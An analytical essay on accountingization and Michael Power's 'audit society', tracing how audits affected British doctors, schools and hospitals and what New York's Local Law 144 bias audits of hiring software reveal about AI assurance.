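# Accountingization and the audit society: what the history of auditing suggests about AI assurance

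## Accountingization: how accounting categories displace professional judgment

Accountingization occurs when accounting categories and measures displace a profession's own values and judgment. The term comes from critical accounting research, which studies how accounting affects people and organisations. It raises the general question of how expert work changes when experts have to produce proof for outsiders that the work is sound.

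An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone independent of the party being checked, who then reports a conclusion. It is one form of assurance, the wider work of giving outsiders justified confidence in a claim. In AI safety, an evaluation is a direct test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own testing procedure has not evaluated the model, though a reader of the audit report could easily think so. The question matters for AI now because the leading AI companies are arranging outside audits in late 2026, but the people who have studied it longest did so in doctors' surgeries, schools and hospitals.

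Much of their evidence is British. Between 1979 and 1997, Conservative governments reorganised public services in a way that scholars called New Public Management. They split large public bodies into units with their own budgets, made providers compete for contracts, borrowed management styles from business, wrote down measurable standards, and judged people by outputs. Family doctors' pay came to depend partly on hitting targets. Headteachers got budgets to manage and had to publish exam results. Many civil servants moved into executive agencies that had to report against financial targets and performance measures.

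Michael Power and Richard Laughlin coined the term "accountingization" in a 1992 chapter called "Critical Theory and Accounting". Power later wrote *The Audit Society*, about societies that rely on formal checking. Fırtın (2022), in *Accounting, Professions, and Performativity*, quotes them calling the term "an ugly word". They coined it to describe how economic language takes over public organisations and economic reasoning follows.

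The theory behind accountingization comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and *The impact of accounting disturbances on organizational micro-practices in the schools' sector*, a study of three English secondary schools, summarizes it. People share a stock of norms and meanings, which Habermas calls the lifeworld. They also build systems, which are established patterns of action that spare them from discussing everything. A hospital's payroll, for example, pays nurses each month without a new debate about what they deserve. Money and power (much of it exercised through law) steer these systems, ideally in line with values people already hold. Habermas calls it colonization when money and power instead begin to settle matters that people used to settle by argument, and the shared values narrow as a result.

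Not all steering does this. A rule that a school must keep receipts, for example, regulates an activity that people already recognise as theirs. Constitutive steering creates a new activity unconnected to what they value. Laughlin and his colleague Jane Broadbent applied this scheme, originally about whole societies, to single organisations, with accounting as one of the steering mechanisms. They expected constitutive steering to cause most of the trouble.

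Christopher Hood used the word much more narrowly in 1995. According to Fırtın, he meant setting up explicit cost categories and cost centres where costs had been pooled. A hospital that starts charging each ward for its own blood tests has gone through accountingization in Hood's sense, even if doctors order as many tests as before. Lapsley (1998), writing as a sceptic in *Reforming the Public Sector*, took the critics to mean the displacement of a public service's core values by "the invasive influence of financial measures and imperatives". This version is the one worth testing, because it could turn out to be false. The risk is that researchers will see new cost centres and conclude, without further evidence, that core values have been displaced.

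### The family doctors' contract of 1990

When accounting categories displace professional judgment, they do so in steps. Someone with authority imposes a category, staff record their work in it, and funding comes to depend on those records. Eventually, people reason in the category's terms without anyone pressing them to.

The best-developed case comes from the long study of schools and general practices by Broadbent, Laughlin and their colleagues. Broadbent's doctoral thesis, *The values underlying accounting* (1995), compares the two settings, and the chapter *Developing the Issues and Implications of the Formation 'Absorbing Groups'* draws on interviews in 36 practices. General practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, are independent contractors to the National Health Service, so each practice is also a small business, and the contract fixes what it earns.

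In April 1990 the government changed the contract so that it paid for some services by coverage instead of per item. A practice with 1,000 women due for cervical screening earned nothing for 499 smears, received a payment when it reached 500, and moved to a higher payment at 800. A smear is worth the same to the patient whether she is the 499th or the 500th. The government also paid for health promotion clinics, where staff advised people who were not ill, provided that ten patients attended.

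Practices also had to record their work to show the local health authority that they had done it. Under a later revision, they logged patients' smoking, drinking, height, weight and blood pressure and filed plans for improvement. "We live by forms", one practice manager said. The same revision replaced the clinic fees with three payment bands. Broadbent suspects that the government did this because practices had set up so many clinics that paying for them all had become expensive.

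Under the old payments, a GP could control her income the same way she controls her work, one patient at a time. But no one can manage progress towards 80% coverage of a population from within individual consultations. Someone had to track the totals across patients, so the practice added a layer of planning it had not needed before.

One nurse's remark illustrates the last step. Under the ten-patient rule, she said, "I had to justify why I was here by producing the numbers". She added that the doctors had not pressured her and that this was her own reading of the situation. A GP described the effect on work outside the targets: "Epilepsy was not a target and therefore downgraded."

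### Absorption

Most of the doctors, though, did not go along. Nearly all of them disliked the contract's idea of health promotion, whether they saw themselves as scientists, as old-fashioned family doctors or as practitioners of holistic medicine. One said doctors were not trained to do a social worker's job. Two trials published in 1994 also gave them some medical support, finding that general health checks made no difference to outcomes in some areas and only a slight difference in others.

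Every practice in the study complied, but the GPs handed the clinics to nurses and the paperwork to practice managers. Only one of the 36 practices had no nurse, and only one had no manager. Nationally, the number of full-time-equivalent practice nurses rose from an estimated 1,921 in 1984 to 7,520 in 1990. Broadbent and Laughlin use the term "absorption" for this arrangement, in which a few people in an organisation handle the outside accounting demands so that the core work stays the same. Broadbent concluded that GPs had not significantly changed how they treated patients.

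The delegated work put a strain on practice managers. They worried about whether the money would come in, and several missed the contact with patients they used to have. "What I do is absorb the pressure", one said. Another gave the doctors' motto as "why keep a dog and bark yourself". All of the nurses and most of the managers were women, while most of the doctors were men, and the doctors ranked the delegated work below their own. But many nurses enjoyed the clinics and the independence that came with them, and Broadbent saw the beginnings of a new professional group.

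She also saw how the arrangement could fail. Some GPs had begun to hire men as managers because they thought men were better at management. Early signs were that these men challenged the doctors more and treated the health authority as an ally. This might have brought management into the consulting room, even where a GP had hired the manager to prevent that.

The evidence for this finding comes largely from interviews with doctors, nurses and managers. The interviews are good evidence that GPs resented the contract and passed the work down, but weaker evidence that treatment stayed the same, because doctors who are proud of their clinical independence may not be reliable witnesses to its loss. The finding also depends on whose work counts as core. Patients who saw a nurse for a check of weight, smoking and blood pressure were directly subject to the contract's categories, however well the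 doctor had protected his own practice.

Accounting was less fully contained in the schools. Under Local Management of Schools, which followed from the Education Reform Act of 1988, local authorities handed budgets to schools and set the amounts mainly by pupil numbers. In one school, the headteacher told the governors that the budget required a redundancy. They agreed reluctantly, and no one questioned whether it was essential. Blame fell on the budget, and the head kept good relations with the staff. At another school, a shortage of money forced a reorganisation of teaching. The governors got costed options for furniture and energy saving, but the head never put the educational choices to them in financial terms. Heads used accounting when it helped them and kept it away from teaching when they could. None of the schools used the budget to rethink its activities from scratch.

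Broadbent and Laughlin (1998), in *Resisting the “new public management”*, later used more data to compare schools and GP practices over time. Staff in both still saw many of the changes as unhelpful, intrusive and potentially dangerous to their core work. The ways of absorbing the changes shifted as the demands did, so people have to keep doing the work of absorption.

### Did accounting take hold in hospitals?

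Hospitals are a good test of whether accounting displaces professional values wherever it goes, because governments pushed accounting hard there. In the mid-1980s the health department introduced management budgeting and then resource management, both meant to make hospital doctors more efficient. Lapsley describes the result as a well-known accounting failure. The systems were too simple to capture how doctors make decisions, the computing was cumbersome, and the designers had underestimated the job. General managers, who were supposed to take charge, mostly avoided confronting the doctors unless money was extremely short.

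Lapsley's survey of other sectors found mixed results. Managers at the National Coal Board followed physical production plans and gave limited attention to financial ones. At British Rail, by contrast, commercial managers prevailed over the old public service ethos. Social workers who bought care for clients preferred loose contracts that allowed for difficult cases, and charities under financial strain kept their values. Lapsley also objects to the assumption that all accounting does harm, because professionals ration care whether or not anyone counts the cost, and figures can make opaque decisions visible. This is a fair point, and the critics' vocabulary makes it hard to express.

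Nearly a decade later, Lapsley (2007), in *Accountingization, trust and medical dilemmas*, still found only limited evidence that clinical budgets dominated clinical decisions. He did find that a central agency was directing which treatments were appropriate based on their cost-effectiveness. Gebreiter (2016) likewise describes medicine as more resilient than other professions, with accounting reforms often operating alongside hospitals' medical work without changing it.

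Intensive care is a hard test of accountingization because the beds are costly and the decisions urgent. *Accountingization vs. legitimation* (Kurunmaki, Lapsley and Melia, 2003) compared how units used accounting information, and Fırtın summarises the result as a mix of resistance and some welcome from medical professionals. A later report by the same team, *Costs, care and rationing* (2006), covers Britain and Finland. In the British units, clinicians' knowledge dominated decisions about resources and accountants supported them. Finland had no well-developed management accounting profession, and clinicians there learned the accounting and used it themselves. Neither country fits the picture of accountants overruling doctors. The Finnish case is more difficult for the theory, because it is hard to say whether a doctor who reasons fluently about costs has lost her judgment or added to it.

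A study of one intensive care unit in Sydney points the other way. *Accounting for health-care outcomes* drew on interviews with 15 clinical managers and focus groups with 29 nurses, and found that managers' attention to abstract goals such as budgets took away from running the clinical work. This is a different kind of harm, because budgets can take up managers' time without changing anyone's values.

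### Professionals who count

Gebreiter (2021), in *Accountingization, colonization and hybridization in historical perspective*, studied professional journals and government reports from the late 1960s to the early 2000s and found that doctors did much to bring accounting into medicine, a role missing from the discussion so far. A movement within medicine wanted to replace the intuitive "art" of the individual physician with explicit, standardised, scientific practice. By the early 2000s it had become mainstream under the name of evidence-based medicine. Its members cooperated with accountants and health economists against the traditionalists in their own profession. Together they produced tools such as the costed care pathway, a standard course of treatment with prices attached, and the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length and quality of life in one number.

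In Gebreiter's history, individual doctors lost power while clinical expertise gained it, because administrators could also use that expertise once it was written down. The journals and reports are better evidence of what reformers argued for than of what happened on the wards, but the history fits well with Lapsley's later finding. Budgets failed to change what doctors did in the 1980s, and cost came back in through clinical standards that doctors had helped to write. Researchers who looked for accountants overruling surgeons may have missed this influence.

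In Fırtın's four case studies, based on interviews, observation and documents, professionals sometimes adapted to accounting measures and sometimes worked around or challenged them. Swedish schools tied teachers' annual pay reviews to measured performance to get them to perform better, but teachers found they could earn more by changing jobs and renegotiating their basic salary. In a Swedish emergency unit, a pilot scheme paid physicians extra per patient to encourage overtime and cut waiting times. Staff accepted the measure with little resistance, which Fırtın thinks was partly because they already sorted patients into coded categories. Social workers in a Swedish municipality used several calculations at once, some of them conflicting, to match a client's needs to the available services and the budget. During the pandemic in Turkey, medical professionals challenged the figures on infections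 and deaths by building counter-accounts.

These cases make it hard to keep describing accountingization as a one-way takeover. But Fırtın defines accounting very broadly, as any organised way of calculating and valuing. If sorting patients by colour counts as accounting, then every profession has always been full of it, and it is difficult to say what an absence of accountingization would look like. Lapsley's narrower definition still lets us tell whether accountingization has occurred.

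### When displacement happens

No one has run a controlled test, so researchers have to infer the conditions by comparing cases that differ in many ways at once.

Money has the clearest effect. Doctors could mostly ignore the information that hospital budgets gave them in the 1980s. The 1990 contract, however, changed what a practice earned, and within a few years every practice studied had reorganised. The Swedish case is a reason not to read too much into this, because pay also changed how teachers behaved but did not lead them to teach better.

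A measure's effect also depends on whether it describes work that people already do or creates work they would not otherwise have chosen. The researchers interviewed 24 teachers and bursars in the three English secondary schools and found that measures of the second kind had the greatest influence on daily practice. The responses were often hard to interpret. The researchers' framework includes "mock obedience", in which people change what they do but keep their values, and "devious compliance", in which they also voice support. An outsider would struggle to distinguish either from a real change in values.

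Lapsley thought accounting categories were most likely to displace professional judgment in services that depend heavily on it. Outsiders cannot inspect judgment directly, so this is where they most want a measure, even though a measure leaves out the most here. The hospital doctors depended on judgment more than almost anyone but gave up little, because their power protected them. GPs employed the nurses and managers who took on the new work. Professionals with nobody to delegate to have to fill in the forms themselves, so the people whose judgment is at stake get into the habit of thinking in the forms' terms.

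Accounting categories can more easily influence a profession that already counts things in a compatible way, as in the emergency unit, and its members are less likely to notice. Protection from accounting demands can also weaken over time, because the people who absorb those demands develop careers and standards of their own.

Accounting may not even have been the strongest pressure on schools. *The impact of accounting disturbances on organizational micro-practices in the schools’ sector* cites Broadbent and Laughlin among those who argue that changes such as performance inspection affected schools more than accounting did. A headteacher could confine budgeting to the office but not inspection, because inspectors came to judge the school itself.

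## The audit society: how organisations are remade so that they can be audited

Power argued that organisations rearrange themselves so that auditors can check them, and that the resulting audit may tell outsiders little about the work. His argument starts from the fact that most auditors, unlike a school inspector who sits in on lessons, never directly observe the work they report on. He first set it out in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos, and expanded it in *The Audit Society* (1997, second edition 1999). By then Britain had medical, teaching, environmental and value-for-money audits, many of them new. "The Audit Society: Second Thoughts" (2000) traced this growth to New Public Management, wider demands for accountability and the spread of quality assurance as a way of running organisations.

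### From checking the work to checking the checks

Financial auditors cannot recheck every payment a large company makes, so they check samples and test the company's own controls, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also send it. If the controls work, the auditor infers that most of the payments are in order. Power calls this the "control of control" and argues that public bodies copied it from company auditing. In the mid-1990s, the Higher Education Quality Council audited British universities by examining their procedures for monitoring teaching, not by grading lectures.

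This only works if there is a system to examine. A department whose lecturers keep up standards by talking over lunch has nothing to show an auditor, however good those conversations are. So it sets up a committee, keeps minutes, hands out questionnaires and files the results. People have to build auditability, by arranging and recording work so that an auditor can check it.

Standards also come to suit auditing. BS5750, the British quality standard behind the international ISO 9000 series, covered a firm's management system, including its written procedures, records, responsibilities and internal reviews, but set no level of quality for the product. Richard Buetow, then head of quality at Motorola, joked that under ISO 9000 a firm could be certified for making concrete life jackets, provided it followed its documented procedures. BS7750, published in 1992, took the same approach to the environment.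 A company set its own environmental policy and targets and built a system for pursuing them, so two factories with the same certificate could pollute at very different rates.

A BS5750 certificate is some evidence that a supplier will make a product the same way each time, which is useful to a buyer who has already specified a good product. It is much weaker evidence that the product is good. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a scathing reading of an early version of Power's argument, objects that British standards also help people avoid electrical goods that could electrocute them. She is right, but those are product standards, which a laboratory can check by testing the product.

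The auditor still has only a few days to get through the system, so she uses a checklist that fixes in advance which facts count. A worry that matches no item is hard to record and easy to drop. The completed list also protects the auditor from blame, because if the company later fails she can show that she took every required step. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, adds that auditors now have to document their own work for other overseers, so they face the same pressure as the people they check. But in 1994 he wrote that financial auditors find checklists too confining. Maltby finds this hard to reconcile with Power's claim that other audits took financial auditing as their model.

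An audit ends with an opinion, usually in a short standard form. Power wrote in 1994 that the "'fact of audit' reduces anxiety, or more positively, produces comfort". Readers learn that someone has checked, but seldom what they checked or how thoroughly. Accountants have long called a version of this problem the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what it does establish. Investors tend to expect an auditor to catch fraud and warn of collapse, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Power thought the gap suited auditors, who could charge for the higher level of assurance the public expected, and regulators, who could point to it.

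Maltby replies that Power has left out everyone who would gain from a better audit, such as employees and creditors who might have cut their losses after an honest warning. This is a good objection, because Power's claim about comfort concerns what readers think and feel, and he offers much less evidence for it than for the earlier steps in his argument, which anyone can see by reading the standards and procedures.

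### Decoupling and colonization

Power saw two ways for auditing to go wrong. One is decoupling, in which the audit happens alongside the real work without changing it, and the other is colonization, in which the audit's values and measures take over the work. The absorption that Broadbent and Laughlin found in British general practice is a form of decoupling. The GP who saw epilepsy lose priority because it was not a target worked under the same contract, but was describing colonization.

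A decoupled audit wastes money and misleads its readers, but patients may be no worse off. Colonization harms the work itself. The audit report may be accurate, because staff do what the auditor measures, but doing so has made their work worse.

Decoupling and colonization can produce identical paperwork, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what staff do when the measure and their own judgment disagree, and whether time shifts away from work that nobody measures. It also helps to know who makes the records and when. If a compliance office writes them up afterwards, that suggests decoupling. If staff consult them when deciding what to do next, the audit is affecting the work. This still might not be colonization, because a surgeon who follows a checklist may have a good checklist. To judge that, the observer needs some independent idea of what good work looks like.

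Decoupling can also happen when everyone follows the rules. The organisational researchers Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, on whom Power draws, distinguish between adopting a rule but ignoring it and following a rule without achieving its purpose, which they call "means-ends decoupling". Power mentions diversity officers whose job may amount to running one half-day training session a year. The attendance certificates are genuine, so an auditor who checks them will find nothing wrong, even if the firm treats people no more fairly than before.

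### Two styles of control

Power did not want to abolish auditing. *The Audit Explosion* sets out two styles of control. In Style A, outside experts check the work from a distance once it is finished, usually against one number. They have little trust in the people who did it, aim to discipline them, and keep the discussion among themselves. In Style B, people inside the organisation check the work on the spot while it is going on. They draw on several kinds of evidence, much of it not numerical, trust their colleagues to use their own discretion, and debate the results in public.

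Power thought that Britain had moved too far towards Style A, and he wanted to restore the balance by giving more weight to local, face-to-face accountability. This is sensible but vague, because he gives no way to work out how much of each style a hospital or a bank needs. Each style also groups traits that don't always occur together, since an outside agency can use several measures and colleagues can distrust each other. Style B also has failures of its own, as the Enron case showed.

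### What happens when audits fail

Power argued that when an audit fails, people blame the particular auditor and call for more or better audits, so auditing survives its failures and even grows from them. He was writing soon after regulators shut down the bank BCCI and investigators found that the publisher Robert Maxwell had plundered his companies' pension funds.

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and inflated profits through partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave the firm a reason to keep its client happy. Andersen staff worked permanently in Enron's headquarters, and the firm had also taken over internal audit work. The arrangement was local, continuous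 and based on trust, so it had much in common with Style B.

Checks on the auditors did no better. At the time, American accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte's review of Andersen, published a month after Enron's bankruptcy, found Andersen's quality controls satisfactory.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Congress responded to the failed audit much as Power would have predicted, by writing the control of control into law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required managers to assess their companies' internal controls and, at larger companies, required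 the auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls.

Power notes that companies and their advisers then documented their controls far beyond what the law formally required, which he attributes to fear of blame. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and put the average first-year cost of complying with the rules on controls at $4.36 million.

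Auditors' work was still often deficient. The oversight board's staff reported that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. But inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also rely heavily on the audit file, so an auditor who did the work but failed to write it down may count as deficient.

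So Power was largely right about the politics of failure, but the new audits may have produced more than comfort. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. He compared auditors in countries that admitted American inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in controls. The countries differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if inspection improved audits. The reform also produced the 46% figure, whereas before 2002 the public had to rely on reviews like Deloitte's.

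Another, more ordinary explanation for why auditing survives is that shareholders cannot see inside a company and need some kind of check. After a failure, they would ask for a better check whether or not the old one was an empty ritual.

Power went too far when he wrote in 1994 that in the audit society a reduction in audit intensity was "literally unthinkable". In 2007, within five years of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American oversight board replaced its standard for auditing internal controls with a less demanding one, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's opinion on controls. In Britain, the government closed the Audit Commission, which had overseen the audit of local councils, in 2015. Council audits then fell badly behind, and in 2024 a later government announced plans for a Local Audit Office, so Power may yet prove right about Britain.

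### The audit trail

Power's early work did more to explain why governments wanted audits than how people who disliked audits came to run them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) accepts this missing mechanism as one of three weaknesses that critics had raised. His answer is the model in his 2019 paper, published in final form in 2021.

An audit trail is the chain of records that lets someone trace a figure in the accounts back to the event behind it. Power divides the work of producing one into two processes. In process A, someone turns an action into a primary trace, its first standardised record, such as a ticked box or a log entry. In process B, people combine the traces into an account of the whole organisation, which they may reduce further to a score or a ranking. Scholars have studied process B at length, but Power thinks that process A drives it. Each trace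 simplifies the action it records, and combining traces cannot restore the detail left out.

The rest of the model describes how repetition changes people. At first, staff comply because they must, and say openly that the measure is crude. As the records take up more of their time, they stop rejecting the measure and start proposing improvements to it. Eventually they treat the accounts as plain facts about performance, and produce and extend the records without anyone pressing them. Power calls this taken-for-granted quality "facticity" and stresses that it has little to do with accuracy.

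Power illustrates the model with a university researcher who gets an email from a chief executive saying that her work helped his company. She is pleased and thinks little more of it. Then her university has to report on the outside impact of its research, and her dean encourages her to use the email as evidence. She thinks the exercise is crude, but her case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start asking her for advice. By the end she is soliciting such emails. The thank-you email has become a primary trace. He describes the story as "stylized but not entirely fictional". It illustrates the model well but does not test it.

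Power expects the change to come faster where new records resemble those that staff already keep. Airline pilots accept checklists because pilots normally design them, and because the tick that confirms a check also records it. Fear of blame speeds the change too, as does a powerful specialist department that runs the reporting. He adds that people who already rate restaurants and track their own health may object less to ratings at work.

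The Swedish emergency unit that Fırtın studied fits this pattern. The model's main proposition is that repetition weakens resistance, but by Lapsley's account British hospital doctors largely resisted budgets for about two decades. Power could reply that budgets never resembled clinical work, which may be true. But unless researchers measure such conditions in advance, they can use the model to explain either outcome after the fact.

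The model also led Power to make a substantial concession. Turning a value such as sustainability into tasks and records can distort it, but the value stays vague until someone does this, and the process can also give it a visible place in an organisation. His own example is Sarbanes–Oxley. Companies treated the new rules as box-checking, but over time the rules made it visible that internal control mattered. Likewise, a crude student satisfaction score may distort teaching and still make a university pay attention to its students. Power now describes such values as "at risk", and whether an audit helps or harms them has to be judged case by case.

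The fixed route from trace to account may matter less if analysts can combine any digital record with any other. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asks whether the audit society thesis needs adjusting for an age of digital surveillance, and he discusses algorithmic auditing in a 2026 essay.

### Is there an audit society?

Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey's *In Search of the Audit Society* (2000) looked for such a society in British health care, policing and schools, and described the result as more of an audit "mess". Power took up the point in "Second Thoughts". He can answer it from his own definition, because he had never claimed that the various audits formed a coherent system. In 1994 he wrote that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea of audit. This definition protects his thesis but also weakens it, because, as Maltby observes, it lets him count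 almost anything with "audit" in its name. She adds the example of a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles.

The focus on Britain is a more serious problem. Christopher Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries and, as Maltby reports, concluded in 2004 that the role of audit had not increased dramatically and had even declined. Power later responded by moving the argument from countries to organisations. He suggests that the audit-trail model could apply wherever people keep records for outsiders, and draws on the example of American law schools that worry about their rankings. This lets the idea apply more widely, but it does not answer Hood's finding, because an account of how audit becomes established inside organisations cannot show that whole societies have come to depend on it.

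Hood and colleagues also called the thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters chose cases where the effect was already present. A doctor who studies only patients who fell ill after taking a drug cannot tell how many took it and stayed well. Power had invited this criticism in "Evaluating the Audit Explosion" (2003) by urging researchers to concentrate on "the evidence of negative consequences".

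Power replies with propositions about where audit trails should have strong influence and where they should have little, so that researchers can look for settings of the second kind. He then partly retreats from this, saying that a setting free of all the pressures he lists is "difficult to imagine" and that a single counter-case would not necessarily undermine the general logic. Others have started to study resistance. In *Qualitative Research in Accounting & Management*'s anniversary issue on *The Audit Society*, Roel Boomsma reviews how far non-governmental organisations can resist their funders' demands for accountability.

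Maltby also thinks Power's history is thin. The English Exchequer ran a powerful audit in the twelfth century, long before there were company auditors for public bodies to copy. In the mid-nineteenth century, shareholders in Oldham's cotton companies used amateur auditors from among themselves. Local newspapers printed the audited accounts, and the shareholders relied heavily on them. These cases do not refute Power, whose main subject is the period since the 1980s, but the Oldham audits show that an audit can inform the people it is for.

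Her sharpest charge is that the whole literature is "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She notes that Power's typical victim of auditing is a senior expert with years of training and her own filing cabinets. The contrast between doctors and nurses in the general practice study somewhat supports this. But an expert who resents an audit may still be right about it. A factory's BS7750 certificate showed that it had an environmental management system, but people still had to test the water to find out whether the river was clean.

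## What audits of AI systems have checked, and what they have missed

An auditor of an AI system can often test the system as well as check the paperwork around it. Mökander's review of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), separates technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does with different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its developer manages quality. Power's criticism seems to fit process audits best, but the best-documented AI audits so far are mostly tests of software, and they have run into many of the same problems.

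Mökander cites Power's *The Audit Society* for the idea that auditing is a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Power meant the point about comfort as a warning, but Mökander draws a hopeful lesson from it. He argues that although nobody can remove every risk from AI, regular and transparent audits can help parties with competing interests trust each other. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) also put Power's ideas to a more positive use. They start from his 1996 remark that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable" and argue for building auditability into AI development through documentation, logs and traceable data. This is reasonable, since outsiders can do little with a system that leaves no records.

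Writers on AI do not seem to use the word "accountingization". They mostly draw on the older debate through *The Audit Society*, so they share Power's worry about empty checks more than Broadbent and Laughlin's worry about what counting does to a profession. In *Auditability in the digital age*, Power (2026) addresses a different problem, auditors' own use of algorithms. He fears that an audit could become one more app attached to a company's systems, with no independent evidence.

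### New York's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

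The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is therefore outside the law. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and two firms with identical software can have different duties.

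For software that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. The city's rule includes a hypothetical example of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that posted this result would have met the audit requirement. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

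The ratio also depends on whose applicants the auditor counts. Suppose two employers use the same software, one to hire warehouse workers and the other to hire nurses:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled data | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each employer selects one sex at twice the rate of the other, but the pooled audit shows equal selection rates, and both employers may post that audit. Under the city's rule, an employer can rely on pooled data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the software before. The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job.

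Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of software from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results probably came from the same analyses.

### What the ratio leaves out

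The ratio does not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job, so an employer that hired by tossing a coin would score close to 1.00 for any large group. The city allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and sets no requirements for how they produce it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, which is close to testing a coin toss. Test data appeared in only 16% of the audit reports.

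When software gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, women are one ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

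Missing data can matter as much. Suppose an audit covers 100 men and 100 women, half of each group is selected, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The reported ratio is again 1.00. But if all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the true selection rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.67. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of worst-case calculation wherever an audit gave the numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme, and if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

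The law also leaves out age and disability, and auditors may drop any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A job seeker who learns that the software has a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether to avoid it, because nobody has to measure the bias of the people who would otherwise read her application.

### Who complied, and who checked

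In late 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. The team found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. Some may not use such software, some may have decided the law does not cover theirs, and some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

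Employers have a good reason to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost far more. A low ratio on the company's own website would help the plaintiff in such a case. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the team found were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, score below that.

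The posted audits look less carefully selected in the larger collection, where 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a single audit can report dozens of ratios, but many employers still posted an unflattering number.

The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local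 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is not very reassuring from an agency that waited for complaints and rarely received them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better reviews of posted audits and demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

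These promises are the clearest correction to come out of the New York law so far. They came from an audit of the city, which worked because the Comptroller's staff redid the reviews instead of just asking whether the department had a procedure for them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs, but it did so in response to the law, not to an audit result, and its applicants may or may not be better off.

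Local Law 144 is mainly an example of a weak law. An audit can only be decoupled from the real work if someone carries it out, and most of the employers in the sample posted nothing. Any employer that posted a low ratio and carried on as before would be a case of decoupling, but nobody has checked what employers did after posting one. Colonization would mean employers adjusted their software to keep the ratio above 0.8 and chose worse workers as a result. Neither research team reports this.

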